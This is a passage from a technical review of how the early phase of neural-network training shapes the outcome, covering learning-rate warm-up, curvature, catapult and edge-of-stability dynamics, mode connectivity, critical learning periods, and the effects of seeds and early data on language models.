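Alimisis and colleagues estimated the curvature of language models by dividing the change in the gradient between iterations by the distance the weights had moved. In models with 70 to 410 million parameters, trained with very small steps, the estimate fell roughly linearly with the loss for much of early training.

With larger fixed steps, the curvature of the 70M model first fell and then rose. About 20 per cent of the total reduction in loss happened while curvature was falling, compared with 75 per cent in the two-weight example when it started from small weights. The falling phase ended at the same loss for every step size and both initialisations tested. This supports a link between curvature and loss, but the paper's curvature estimate compares gradients from two different batches, so part of it may be sampling noise.

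They also tested a practical schedule that divides the step size by f/C whenever the loss f is above a threshold C. It matched a tuned linear warm-up on language models and a small image transformer, and both did better than no warm-up. The thresholds that worked for language models were between 3.5 and 4.5. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the loss starts near 10.8, and it would still be above 9 after a fifth of its total drop. So the schedule kept the step size low long after the curvature had probably stopped falling. The comparison is imperfect because these runs used Adam instead of SGD.

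Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Adam's stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness, which is the sharpness after rescaling the weights to match.

Whether the sharpness falls at first depends on the initialisation. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) finds that it falls by itself in networks with large initial outputs, such as standard fully connected and residual networks. Networks with small initial outputs, including standard transformers, start in flat regions where the sharpness tends to rise.

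Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, measured the sharpness of LLaMA-2 models with 93 and 170 million parameters. It was extremely low at initialisation, jumped after the first update and then fell. When they shortened the warm-up to 16 iterations, the loss reached a plateau near the end of the warm-up in every run, and it spiked higher with larger steps. For peak step sizes from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁻⁸, the best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak, but it stayed at 1,024 iterations when the peak was doubled again. These runs used a variant of Adam, but the reported eigenvalues are those of the ordinary Hessian, so they only indirectly measure the limit on the step size.

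A growing step also needs to shrink again if the optimiser ignores the length of the gradient. Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?*, study optimisers such as Muon and Lion, whose updates have a length set by the step size alone. Over a full run, they find that curvature depends on the remaining loss quadratically, and that the linear fit works only at the beginning. Their convergence proof then gives a step size proportional to

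Δ/(K₀ + K₁Δ + K₂Δ²),

where Δ is now the current remaining loss and the K's are constants. This step size rises while Δ is large and falls once Δ is small, so the formula produces both warm-up and decay. The proof assumes that the loss is convex along every straight line to the minimum.

### When the first steps are too large

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain how a run can start above the stability limit and still converge. Their simplest model is the two-weight example with m neurons and a target of zero. The weights form two vectors u and v of length m, the prediction is h = u·v/√m, and the loss is h²/2. With λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m as the measure of curvature, one step of gradient descent has exactly two effects:

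- h gets multiplied by 1 − ηλ + η²h²/m;
- λ changes by (ηh²/m)(ηλ − 4).

In a very wide network, h²/m is negligible at first, so the curvature λ stays constant and h shrinks only if η < 2/λ. Training with η below 2/λ is called the lazy regime. If η is between 2/λ and 4/λ, h grows until h² is comparable to m. λ then changes substantially, and it falls because ηλ is below 4. Once λ is below 2/η, h can shrink to zero. If η is above 4/λ, λ grows along with h and training diverges.

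Here is a run with m = 1,000 and η = 1.2, for which 2/η is 1.67.

| Iteration | Prediction h | Loss | Curvature λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 6.9 | 1.97 |
| 8 | 8.53 | 36.3 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5.46 | 14.9 | 1.34 |
| 12 | 1.52 | 1.2 | 1.23 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 1.22 |

Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. The loss rises by a factor of about 70 and then falls to nearly zero, and the run ends at a minimum with much lower curvature. Because h has to grow to about √m, the number of steps is proportional to log m. In practical networks, the effect occurs within about the first 100 steps.

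They found the same three ranges of step size in deep networks trained on the squared error. With ReLU activations, training diverged only above about 12/λ, instead of 4/λ, and the best test accuracy often came from step sizes in the catapult range. There is less evidence about classification losses. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) describes a catapult effect in linear networks trained on the logistic and exponential losses, and finds that the effect depends on how separable the data are.

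Warm-up can replace one large catapult with several small ones. In Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments, each time the increasing step size crossed the limit, the loss rose briefly and the sharpness fell until training was stable again. If the sharpness was already falling by itself, a slow warm-up could avoid most of these jumps in the loss.

### The edge of stability

Later in training, the sharpness tends to rise, which researchers call progressive sharpening. With a fixed step size, it often rises until it reaches 2/η and then stays close to that value, a regime called the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) shows this in an image transformer trained by full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 2/η = 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate, and the loss went up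 and down from step to step but still fell in the long run.

Their explanation begins with a displacement x along the direction q of largest curvature. Around a central point θ, the gradient is approximately

∇f(θ + xq) ≈ ∇f(θ) + xS(θ)q + ½x²∇S(θ),

where S is the sharpness. As x alternates in sign, the middle term averages to zero. The last term contains x², so it does not cancel, and following the negative gradient therefore lowers the sharpness. Larger oscillations lower it faster, until it drops below 2/η and the oscillations die down.

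The two-weight example shows this feedback. At the minimum near (2.06, 0.49), where an earlier run ended, the sharpness is about 9. With η = 0.3, the limit is 6.7, so a run started there cannot stay. The product uv swings around 1 with growing amplitude, and each swing reduces the difference u² − v². After about 15 steps, the run settles near (1.30, 0.77), where the sharpness is 4.6.

In larger networks, the individual oscillations are often chaotic, so Cohen and colleagues model the average path instead. If only one direction is unstable, this central flow is

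dθ/dt = −η[∇f(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)],

where t counts iterations and σ² is the average of x². They choose σ² so that the sharpness stays exactly at 2/η, which gives

σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇f⟩ / ‖∇S‖².

In effect, the flow removes the part of the gradient that would increase the sharpness. A general version covers several unstable directions at once. The derivation is informal, but the flow closely predicted the smoothed loss and the path of the weights in a range of networks. Ordinary gradient flow drifted away from that path once the sharpness reached the limit. The theory covers only full-batch training and does not explain why the sharpness rises. *Edge Flow* (2026) proposes another continuous-time model of the same regime.

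Curvature limits the step size less strictly than the classical condition η < 2/L implies. A step size moderately above 2/L moves the network to a flatter region, while one far above it causes divergence.

### Competing explanations of warm-up

Kalra and Barkeshli conclude that warm-up helps mainly by allowing a larger peak step size. In their experiments on image classifiers and language models, lengthening the warm-up for a fixed peak brought only marginal gains.

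An older explanation is that gradient noise makes Adam's first steps erratic, because Adam has seen too few samples to estimate the size of the gradients reliably. Kalra and Barkeshli dispute this because the preconditioned sharpness also starts high with large batches, where there is little noise. Changing how Adam initialises its estimates lowered this sharpness and gave benefits similar to those of warm-up.

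*Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) examines the optimiser's state more closely. Adam averages recent gradients and then corrects for the average having started at zero. The correction assumes that successive gradients are the same. If they are independent random vectors, it makes the first update 4.4 times too long at the common momentum setting of 0.9, and the tenth still 1.4 times too long. However, an optimiser with updates of constant length still benefited from warm-up on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Two problems remained. Early updates turned the weight vectors through large angles, and the gradients of different samples were so similar that the network's internal representations changed too fast. Optimisers that corrected for them needed much less warm-up or none.

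These findings do not rule out a role for curvature. If a normalising layer makes the output independent of a weight vector's length, halving that length quadruples the curvature and makes each update turn the vector further. Small initial weights would then produce both high curvature and large changes in the vector's direction.

The need for warm-up also depends on the position of the normalising layers. Kosson and colleagues cite earlier work in which putting these layers before each transformer block's main computation, instead of after it, reduced that need. But their position cannot be the whole explanation, because the language models of Alimisis and colleagues used this design and still benefited from warm-up.

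Two experiments from 2026 complicate the curvature explanation. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* uses μP, a way of scaling networks so that the best step size stays the same as the width grows. Kalra and Barkeshli expected warm-up to help little under μP, because these networks start in flat regions. Yet with warm-ups of 1 to 5 per cent of training, instabilities made it impossible to predict the best step size at one width from the best at another. A warm-up of 10 per cent gave noticeably smoother results.

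Topollai and Choromanska (2026) found in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* that the shortest warm-up that prevented failure was often far shorter than the one that gave the lowest final loss. They trained language models with 60 to 350 million parameters for up to 128,000 steps, with many combinations of peak step size and warm-up length. The best runs used 30,000 to 50,000 steps of warm-up, or 23 to 39 per cent of training. Compared with shorter warm-ups that were also stable, some longer ones gave a higher loss at first and a lower loss later.

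They reproduce this reversal with a quadratic loss, whose curvature never changes, so warm-up cannot help there by moving the weights to a flatter region. Consider a direction in which the peak step size times the curvature is 1.95. At the peak step size, the error changes sign at every step and shrinks by only 5 per cent. Smaller steps shrink it much faster, and a step size of 1 divided by the curvature removes it in one step. On average, one step of a linear warm-up reduces the loss in this direction as much as 20 steps at the peak. However, warm-up slows progress in directions of low curvature.

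The quadratic model can't fully explain the very long warm-ups, because a few dozen steps would remove nearly all the error in such a direction. To fit these warm-ups, Topollai and Choromanska assume many errors that decay at very different rates. They also show that sampling noise or changing curvature can make the order of large and small steps matter.

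## Whether the early phase decides the outcome

Early training could determine which weights a run reaches, which function the network computes, or how well that function predicts new data. In the two-weight example, starts at (0.01, 0.01) and (−0.01, −0.01) lead to different weights but the same function. Two image classifiers can compute different functions and make the same number of mistakes, on different images. Early training can also affect quality, as it does on the three-sample dataset where early alignment leaves a poor fit, but Boursier and Flammarion constructed that dataset to show this effect. For ordinary networks, the evidence is strongest that early training determines the weights and weakest that it determines how well the function predicts new data.

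### The loss barrier between two networks

To find out whether two runs ended in the same region, researchers measure the loss barrier between the trained networks. The barrier is the most that the loss rises, along the straight line between their weights, above a linear interpolation of the losses at the two ends. In the two-weight example, the line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through the saddle point at the origin, so the barrier is 1. The line from (1, 1) to the minimum near (2.06, 0.49) has a barrier of only about 0.02. All three minima compute the same function, so the barrier, which is direct evidence about the weights, is only indirect evidence about the function. Larger networks can also compute the same function with different weights, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights changes the weight vector but not the output.

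*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) uses the barrier to find out when the region becomes fixed. It copies a network at iteration k and trains both copies to the end with different random batches. For ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, copies made at the start end up with a barrier between them, but copies made from iteration 2,000 onwards, about three per cent of the way through training, do not. The change comes at iteration 1,000 for VGG-16, and 16 to 20 per cent of the way through training for larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs.

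Copies made later have less training left and a smaller step size, and this alone could keep them together. However, restarting the step-size schedule after the split did not change the result, so the difference must lie in the weights at the time of the split.

The region depends on both the random initial weights and the batches of the first one or two thousand iterations. In the experiment, copies made at iteration 0 share every initial weight and still end up in different regions.

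### What a single changed weight can do

Ordinary training noise disturbs a run at every step, so the experiment above cannot show how small a disturbance is enough to change the outcome. To remove this noise, Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen time, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and then trained both on the same batches in the same order. The change was either random or in the direction of one extra gradient step, and they measured its size relative to the initial weights.

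At initialisation, a change of 0.01 per cent produced a large barrier between the trained networks, as did changing a single weight. After 0.5 per cent of training, the same changes produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through training, only changes as large as 10 per cent of the initial scale produced any barrier. The warm-up covered the first two per cent of training, so the step size was still rising when the sensitivity first dropped.

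Kwok and colleagues then tested whether the copies differed only in the order of their neurons. They reordered the neurons of one copy to match the other as closely as they could, but the barrier did not shrink. The same method reduces barriers between networks with different initial weights, so its failure here suggests that the copies compute different functions, although a better matching might exist.

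Earlier and larger changes also made the copies' internal representations less alike. Averaging the two copies' outputs gave more accurate predictions when their representations were less alike. Averaging helps most when networks make different mistakes, so this is further evidence that the copies had learned different functions. But all the runs reached similar training and test performance, so the tiny early changes affected what the networks computed much more than how well they performed.

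Training was less sensitive with a warm-up ten times longer, batches four times larger or a wider, shallower network, and more sensitive with Adam or weight decay. The wide, shallow network was the least sensitive, possibly because its training is closer to the lazy regime. Even with the longer warm-up, changes to this network at initialisation produced barriers.

In the two-weight example, a small difference between two runs grows by a constant factor per step while both are near the saddle. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially. A single saddle near the start is therefore too simple an explanation for the sensitivity of real networks.

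### When the sensitivity ends

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, used the same design with a change of size 10⁻⁷ and compared the copies at many later times. For VGG-16, they found a turning point near iteration 2,500. A large barrier appeared between the copies only if the change was made before this point and the copies were compared after it. Those copies also assigned different classes to many test images. For ResNet-20, the turning point came between about iterations 100 and 500.

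The Gram matrix also changed quickly and irregularly before the turning point. Afterwards it continued to change, but only within a narrow cone of directions. Later training is thus more predictable than early training, but it is not lazy in the strict sense, which requires a nearly constant Gram matrix.

| Disturbance | Network | When sensitivity ends or drops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different batches from the split onwards | ResNet-20 | Iteration 2,000 | *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* |
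| Different batches from the split onwards | VGG-16 | Iteration 1,000 | *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* |
| One tiny change | ResNet-20 | Iterations 100–500 | Zhou and colleagues |
| One tiny change | VGG-16 | Iteration 2,500 | Zhou and colleagues |
| One small change | ResNet-20 | Sharp drop by 0.5% of training | Kwok and colleagues |

The figures for ResNet-20 are consistent, because a network should become resistant to one tiny change before it becomes resistant to constant noise. The figures for VGG-16 show the reverse order, since one tiny change could still separate the copies up to iteration 2,500, but different batches no longer separated them after iteration 1,000. This may be partly because the 2019 paper measured the barrier in classification error and Zhou and colleagues measured it in test loss, which can rise without changing the predicted class.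 The turning point is therefore not a fixed property of an architecture.

Even without a loss barrier, a run may not have fully settled. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) measures both the loss and the curvature along the line between copies. As the copies split later in training, the loss barrier disappears while the curvature still varies strongly along the line. Sampling noise tends to push the weights out of sharply curved regions, so high curvature can keep two runs apart even where the loss is flat along the line.

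Early training fixes the low-loss region a network ends up in more firmly than the function it computes, since two networks in the same region can compute different functions. *Flat oceans* (2026) trained copies of small networks from a shared checkpoint, with the same weights and optimiser state but different batch orders. For most pairs, the loss stayed low all along the line between their weights, but the outputs still varied appreciably.

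### Sensitivity after pretraining

Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on a new task, so it starts from weights that are far from random. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. They also did the reverse. Fine-tuning from the end of pretraining was much more stable than training from random weights, but fine-tuning from a checkpoint 0.24 per cent of the way through pretraining was about as sensitive as ordinary training.

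Longer pretraining did not always make language models more stable during fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. OLMo models fine-tuned on mathematical word problems also became less stable with longer pretraining in some cases. In all these settings, fine-tuning had its own sensitive early phase, when changes had larger effects than they did later.

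### Rewinding a pruned network

Pruning experiments give evidence about how the early phase affects the final network's accuracy. Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20 to the end, removed the 20 per cent of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the rest to their values at an earlier iteration k, and trained again. They repeated this many times, leaving 16.8 per cent of the weights after eight rounds. A network this small matched the accuracy of the full one when k was 500 but not when k was 0, and resetting to points later than iteration 2,000 brought essentially no further gain.

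They then altered the starting state to find out what the first 500 iterations had contributed.

| Starting state of the pruned network | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Weights from iteration 500 | Matches the full network |
| Magnitudes from iteration 500, signs from iteration 0 | Between the results for iterations 0 and 500 |
| Signs from iteration 500, magnitudes from iteration 0 | No better than iteration 0 |
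| Weights from iteration 500, shuffled within each layer | No better than iteration 0 |
| Weights from iteration 500 plus random noise | Falls to the level of iteration 0 once the noise exceeds 0.5 to 1 times the initial spread of the weights |
| Weights after up to 10 epochs on random labels | No better than iteration 0 |
| Weights after 40 epochs of predicting how an image was rotated | Similar to iteration 500 |
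| Weights after 40 epochs on blurred images with correct labels | Similar to iteration 500 |
| Weights after pretraining on rotation with blurred images | No better than iteration 0 |

The shuffling result shows that a good starting state depends on more than a suitable distribution of weights in each layer. However, shuffling also changes the weights substantially, and across all the alterations, the size of the change predicted accuracy fairly well. By iteration 2,000, the networks were more robust and could tolerate noise as large as the initial spread of the weights.

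The pretraining results show that a network can make the progress of the first 500 iterations without the labels of the final task. Pretraining the network to predict rotations, which uses no class labels, took 40 epochs to achieve what ordinary training does in 1.25. The labels therefore speed up this stage by a factor of about 32, while random labels prevent it.

These results are weaker evidence about full networks. The unpruned network trains well from the same random start, so nothing is wrong with its initial weights. The failure at k = 0 may come from the choice of weights to keep, which is based on the end of one run. A new run from iteration 0 can end in a different region, where other weights would be needed. This fits a finding in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that pruned networks reach full accuracy only when different batches no longer lead them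 to different regions.

### Blurred images at the start

*Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) directly tests whether bad data early in training can permanently damage a network. The idea comes from animal development. A kitten deprived of normal vision in one eye for long enough after birth never fully recovers it, but the same deprivation later in life does much less harm.

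One experiment imitated a cataract by shrinking CIFAR-10 images from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging them again, which removes the fine detail. A convolutional network trained on these blurred images for a varying number of epochs and then on sharp images for another 160, while a control network trained only on sharp images for 160 epochs. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final accuracy was clearly lower, and in the worst case the error was three times that of the control. When the blur lasted for 40 epochs but began at different times, it did the most damage if it began around epoch 30 and little or none if it began late in training.

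Networks recovered fully after training on upside-down images or with the class labels swapped. Replacing the images with random noise did lasting damage, but less than blurring them did. Achille and colleagues explain that a network learns almost nothing from noise, but learns from blurred images that fine detail is absent.

They also measured the Fisher information, which describes how strongly the network's predictions depend on its weights. It rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the sensitivity to blur followed the same curve. In a normally trained network, the middle layers had the highest Fisher information. After a long period of blur, the upper layers did, and this barely changed once the images were sharp. These measurements show where the network failed to adapt, but the correlation between the two curves does not establish the cause.

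The damage was worse in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2024) finds critical periods in networks without nonlinear activations too, so the effect does not depend on neurons switching off.

Regularisation methods such as weight decay, which discourage overfitting, also seem to matter mostly early in training. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, found that removing them after an initial period had little effect on accuracy. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, use this to save computation. They estimate the end of the critical period from how fast the weights are still turning away from their initial direction, then stop generating extra training images. This cut training time by up to 60 per cent with a negligible loss of accuracy.

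### Early data or a small step size

In the main experiment of Achille and colleagues, the step size shrank by three per cent per epoch, whether the images were blurred or sharp. It was at 16 per cent of its initial value after 60 epochs of blur, and at 1.4 per cent after 140. The blurred network then trained on sharp images for as many epochs as the control, but its step sizes over those epochs added up to only 16 or 1.4 per cent of the control's total. The damage might therefore have lasted because the later steps were too small to repair it.

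Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested this with a ResNet-18. With the original step-size schedule, the blur caused the same kind of permanent loss in accuracy. When Pawlak reset the step size to its initial value of 0.1 as the images became sharp, the accuracy gap almost disappeared. The smaller the reset value, the less accuracy the network recovered.

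Achille and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection. They repeated their experiment with a constant step size of 0.001 and still found a critical period, though a longer one, so the damage does not require a shrinking step size. But 0.001 is 50 times smaller than the initial step size of their main experiment, so it remains unclear whether the damage would survive large steps.

A small step size cannot be the whole cause either. If it were, every disturbance of the same length would do similar damage, since the schedule was the same for all of them. But networks recovered from upside-down images, and random noise did less harm than blur, even though it leaves nearly everything still to learn. Pawlak also found large differences between types of distortion. Changes in brightness did no measurable harm, fog and moderate blur lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points,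 and coarse pixelation lowered it more. Most plausibly, the early data give the network unsuitable features, and small later steps prevent it from replacing them.

This also explains an apparent contradiction with the pruning experiments, where 40 epochs of training on blurred images were useful preparation. Frankle and colleagues then trained the network normally, treating the pretrained weights as a new initialisation, so the step size started again at its full value.

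Restarting does not repair everything, since a small gap remained after the blur. When Pawlak blurred only some of the classes, the network later tended to mistake images of other classes for the blurred ones. A larger step size did less to correct these errors, which are also harder to notice because overall accuracy can stay high.

### Starting on part of the data

A network can also start badly on clean data if there is too little of it. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) describes networks that first train on part of CIFAR-10 until they converge, then on all of it. These warm-started networks end up less accurate than networks that see all the data from the start. The gap narrows as the first part grows.

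Pawlak reproduced this by training first on only 1,000 images, two per cent of the training set. The damage was greater than with blurred images, but resetting the step size removed it completely. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) likewise finds that raising the step size relative to the length of the weights closes the warm-starting gap, but warns that doing so can make training unstable.

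A different remedy in the 2019 paper, called shrink-perturb, multiplies all the weights by a factor below 1 and adds a little random noise before the second round. This also closes the gap. Part of its effect may also come from the step size, because halving the weights before a normalising layer makes each step change their direction by about four times as much.

How well each remedy works depends on the network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) compares several on networks trained on half the data for 100 epochs, then on all of it for another 100. Penalties on the weights worked well in most small networks but not in VGG-16, where shrink-perturb and resetting the last layer worked well. Those two methods made little difference in small networks.

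### How long the initial scale matters

Step size also determines whether a network's accuracy depends on the scale of its initial weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained nine-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 from initial scales between 0.1 and 2.5. They used SGD with an initial step size of 0.001 and a batch size of 128. Every network classified at least 99.5 per cent of the training images correctly, but test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the difference essentially unchanged.

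The difference depends strongly on how the network is trained:

| Training method, batch size 128 | Spread in test accuracy between initial scales |
|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 23.8 points |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| SGD, step size 0.01, strong weight decay | 0.3 points |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| Standard tuned recipe with SGD | 0.0 points |

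The tuned recipe used a step size of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered training images, and it reached the highest accuracy, 94.2 per cent.

These networks contain normalising layers, so initial scale and step size are closely related. In layers followed by normalisation, weights that are 25 times larger change direction 625 times less per step under SGD. A run from the largest scale therefore begins like a run with a tiny step size. Weight decay removes this effect by shrinking the weights. Das and colleagues measure the progress of this shrinking by multiplying the sum of all step sizes by the strength of the decay, so the number of epochs alone is a poor guide to it.

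The initial scale can thus have a large and lasting effect on quality, but standard training methods remove that effect. The experiment varied only the scale, so it does not rule out that a trained network retains other features of its initial weights. Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that it retains a good deal.

### Random seeds in language models

For language models, the random seed makes very little difference to the training loss. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the losses of repeated runs of a 124-million-parameter model differed, on average over training, by 0.011 when only the initial weights changed and by 0.016 when only the data order changed. Both differences are below 0.2 per cent of OLMo-7B's total drop in loss. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also finds that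 data order may matter slightly more than initial weights in the Pythia models, although training follows much the same course with most seeds.

Models with similar losses can differ greatly in what they can learn next. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities. The models differed only in initial weights and data order, and their final losses were within five per cent of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities in the same part of the world and tested it on combinations from the Americas and elsewhere. Accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, and only 15 models reached 30 per cent.

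The result depended on both the initial weights and the data order. When Yang and Park combined the initial weights of one run with the data order of another, the original scores no longer predicted the outcome. The region where an image classifier ends training also depends on both.

The difference lay in the models' internal representations of the cities. Training a poor model to imitate a good model's representations raised its accuracy from about 7 to about 28 per cent. Imitating only the good model's outputs did not help. Yang and Park partly confirmed this in two real language models. Ten versions of Pythia-410M that differ only in their seeds scored between 30 and 54 per cent on questions that require combining two facts, and transferring representations again improved weak versions.

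This is good evidence that chance during pretraining can affect quality in ways the loss does not reflect, but not yet that the early phase is responsible, because the runs differed from beginning to end. Showing that would require copying a model at various points in pretraining and measuring when the copies start to give similar results.

### Early data in language models

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) varied the early data and kept the later data the same. They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training, and mostly on English for the second half. The models that began with something other than English had a higher final loss on English at every size.

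However, the models that began with English also saw about twice as much English. Harwani and Zheng observe that each half was largely long enough for the models to converge, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. They also did not restart the step-size schedule between the halves, so the experiment has the same ambiguity as the one with blurred images. The models that began with other data generally did better on tests that included both kinds of data, so their early training was still useful.

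In simpler experiments on image classification, Harwani and Zheng trained networks on random labels before training them on another task. Sufficiently wide networks fully recovered from the random labels and used different neurons for the later task. Narrow networks had to reuse neurons that the random labels had already shaped, and they never fully recovered.

A speech-recognition experiment found no such harm. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained models on one language and then switched abruptly to another. Within 4,000 updates of switching from German to French, a model recognised German no better than if it ignored the sound. It reached 93.6 per cent accuracy in French, compared with 93.7 per cent for a model trained only on French for the same total number of updates.

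The first language still left a trace in the lowest layers. Models trained on it early later relearned it 14 per cent faster than models without that exposure learned it, and this advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced their lowest layers with those of an unexposed model. Early data can therefore have a lasting effect on a network without making it worse at its final task.

Most individual documents have only a small effect on the trained model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measures how one added copy of a document changes the predictions of an OLMo 2 model. After 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 68 per cent of the peak effect remained, and after 12,000 to 16,000 updates only 19 per cent. At the end of training, however, documents from early and late in the run had effects of similar size. The effects of the later documents had had less time to fade,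 but the model had seen those documents at a smaller step size.

Some researchers try to exploit the early phase by first training briefly on artificial data, such as sequences of nested brackets, with mixed results. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that the gains on ordinary language tasks persisted with all three random seeds in a model with 3 billion parameters, although the effect on a grammar test changed sign between seeds. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which used models with 154 million parameters and several natural languages, the same artificial data sometimes helped in one run and did harm in another that differed only by chance. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a particular start is better.

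In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), models with 135 million parameters retained a skill better through later fine-tuning if pretraining had included some of the data for that skill. But "early" in this paper means any time during pretraining, which is far longer than the few thousand iterations in which the image classifiers settled into a region.
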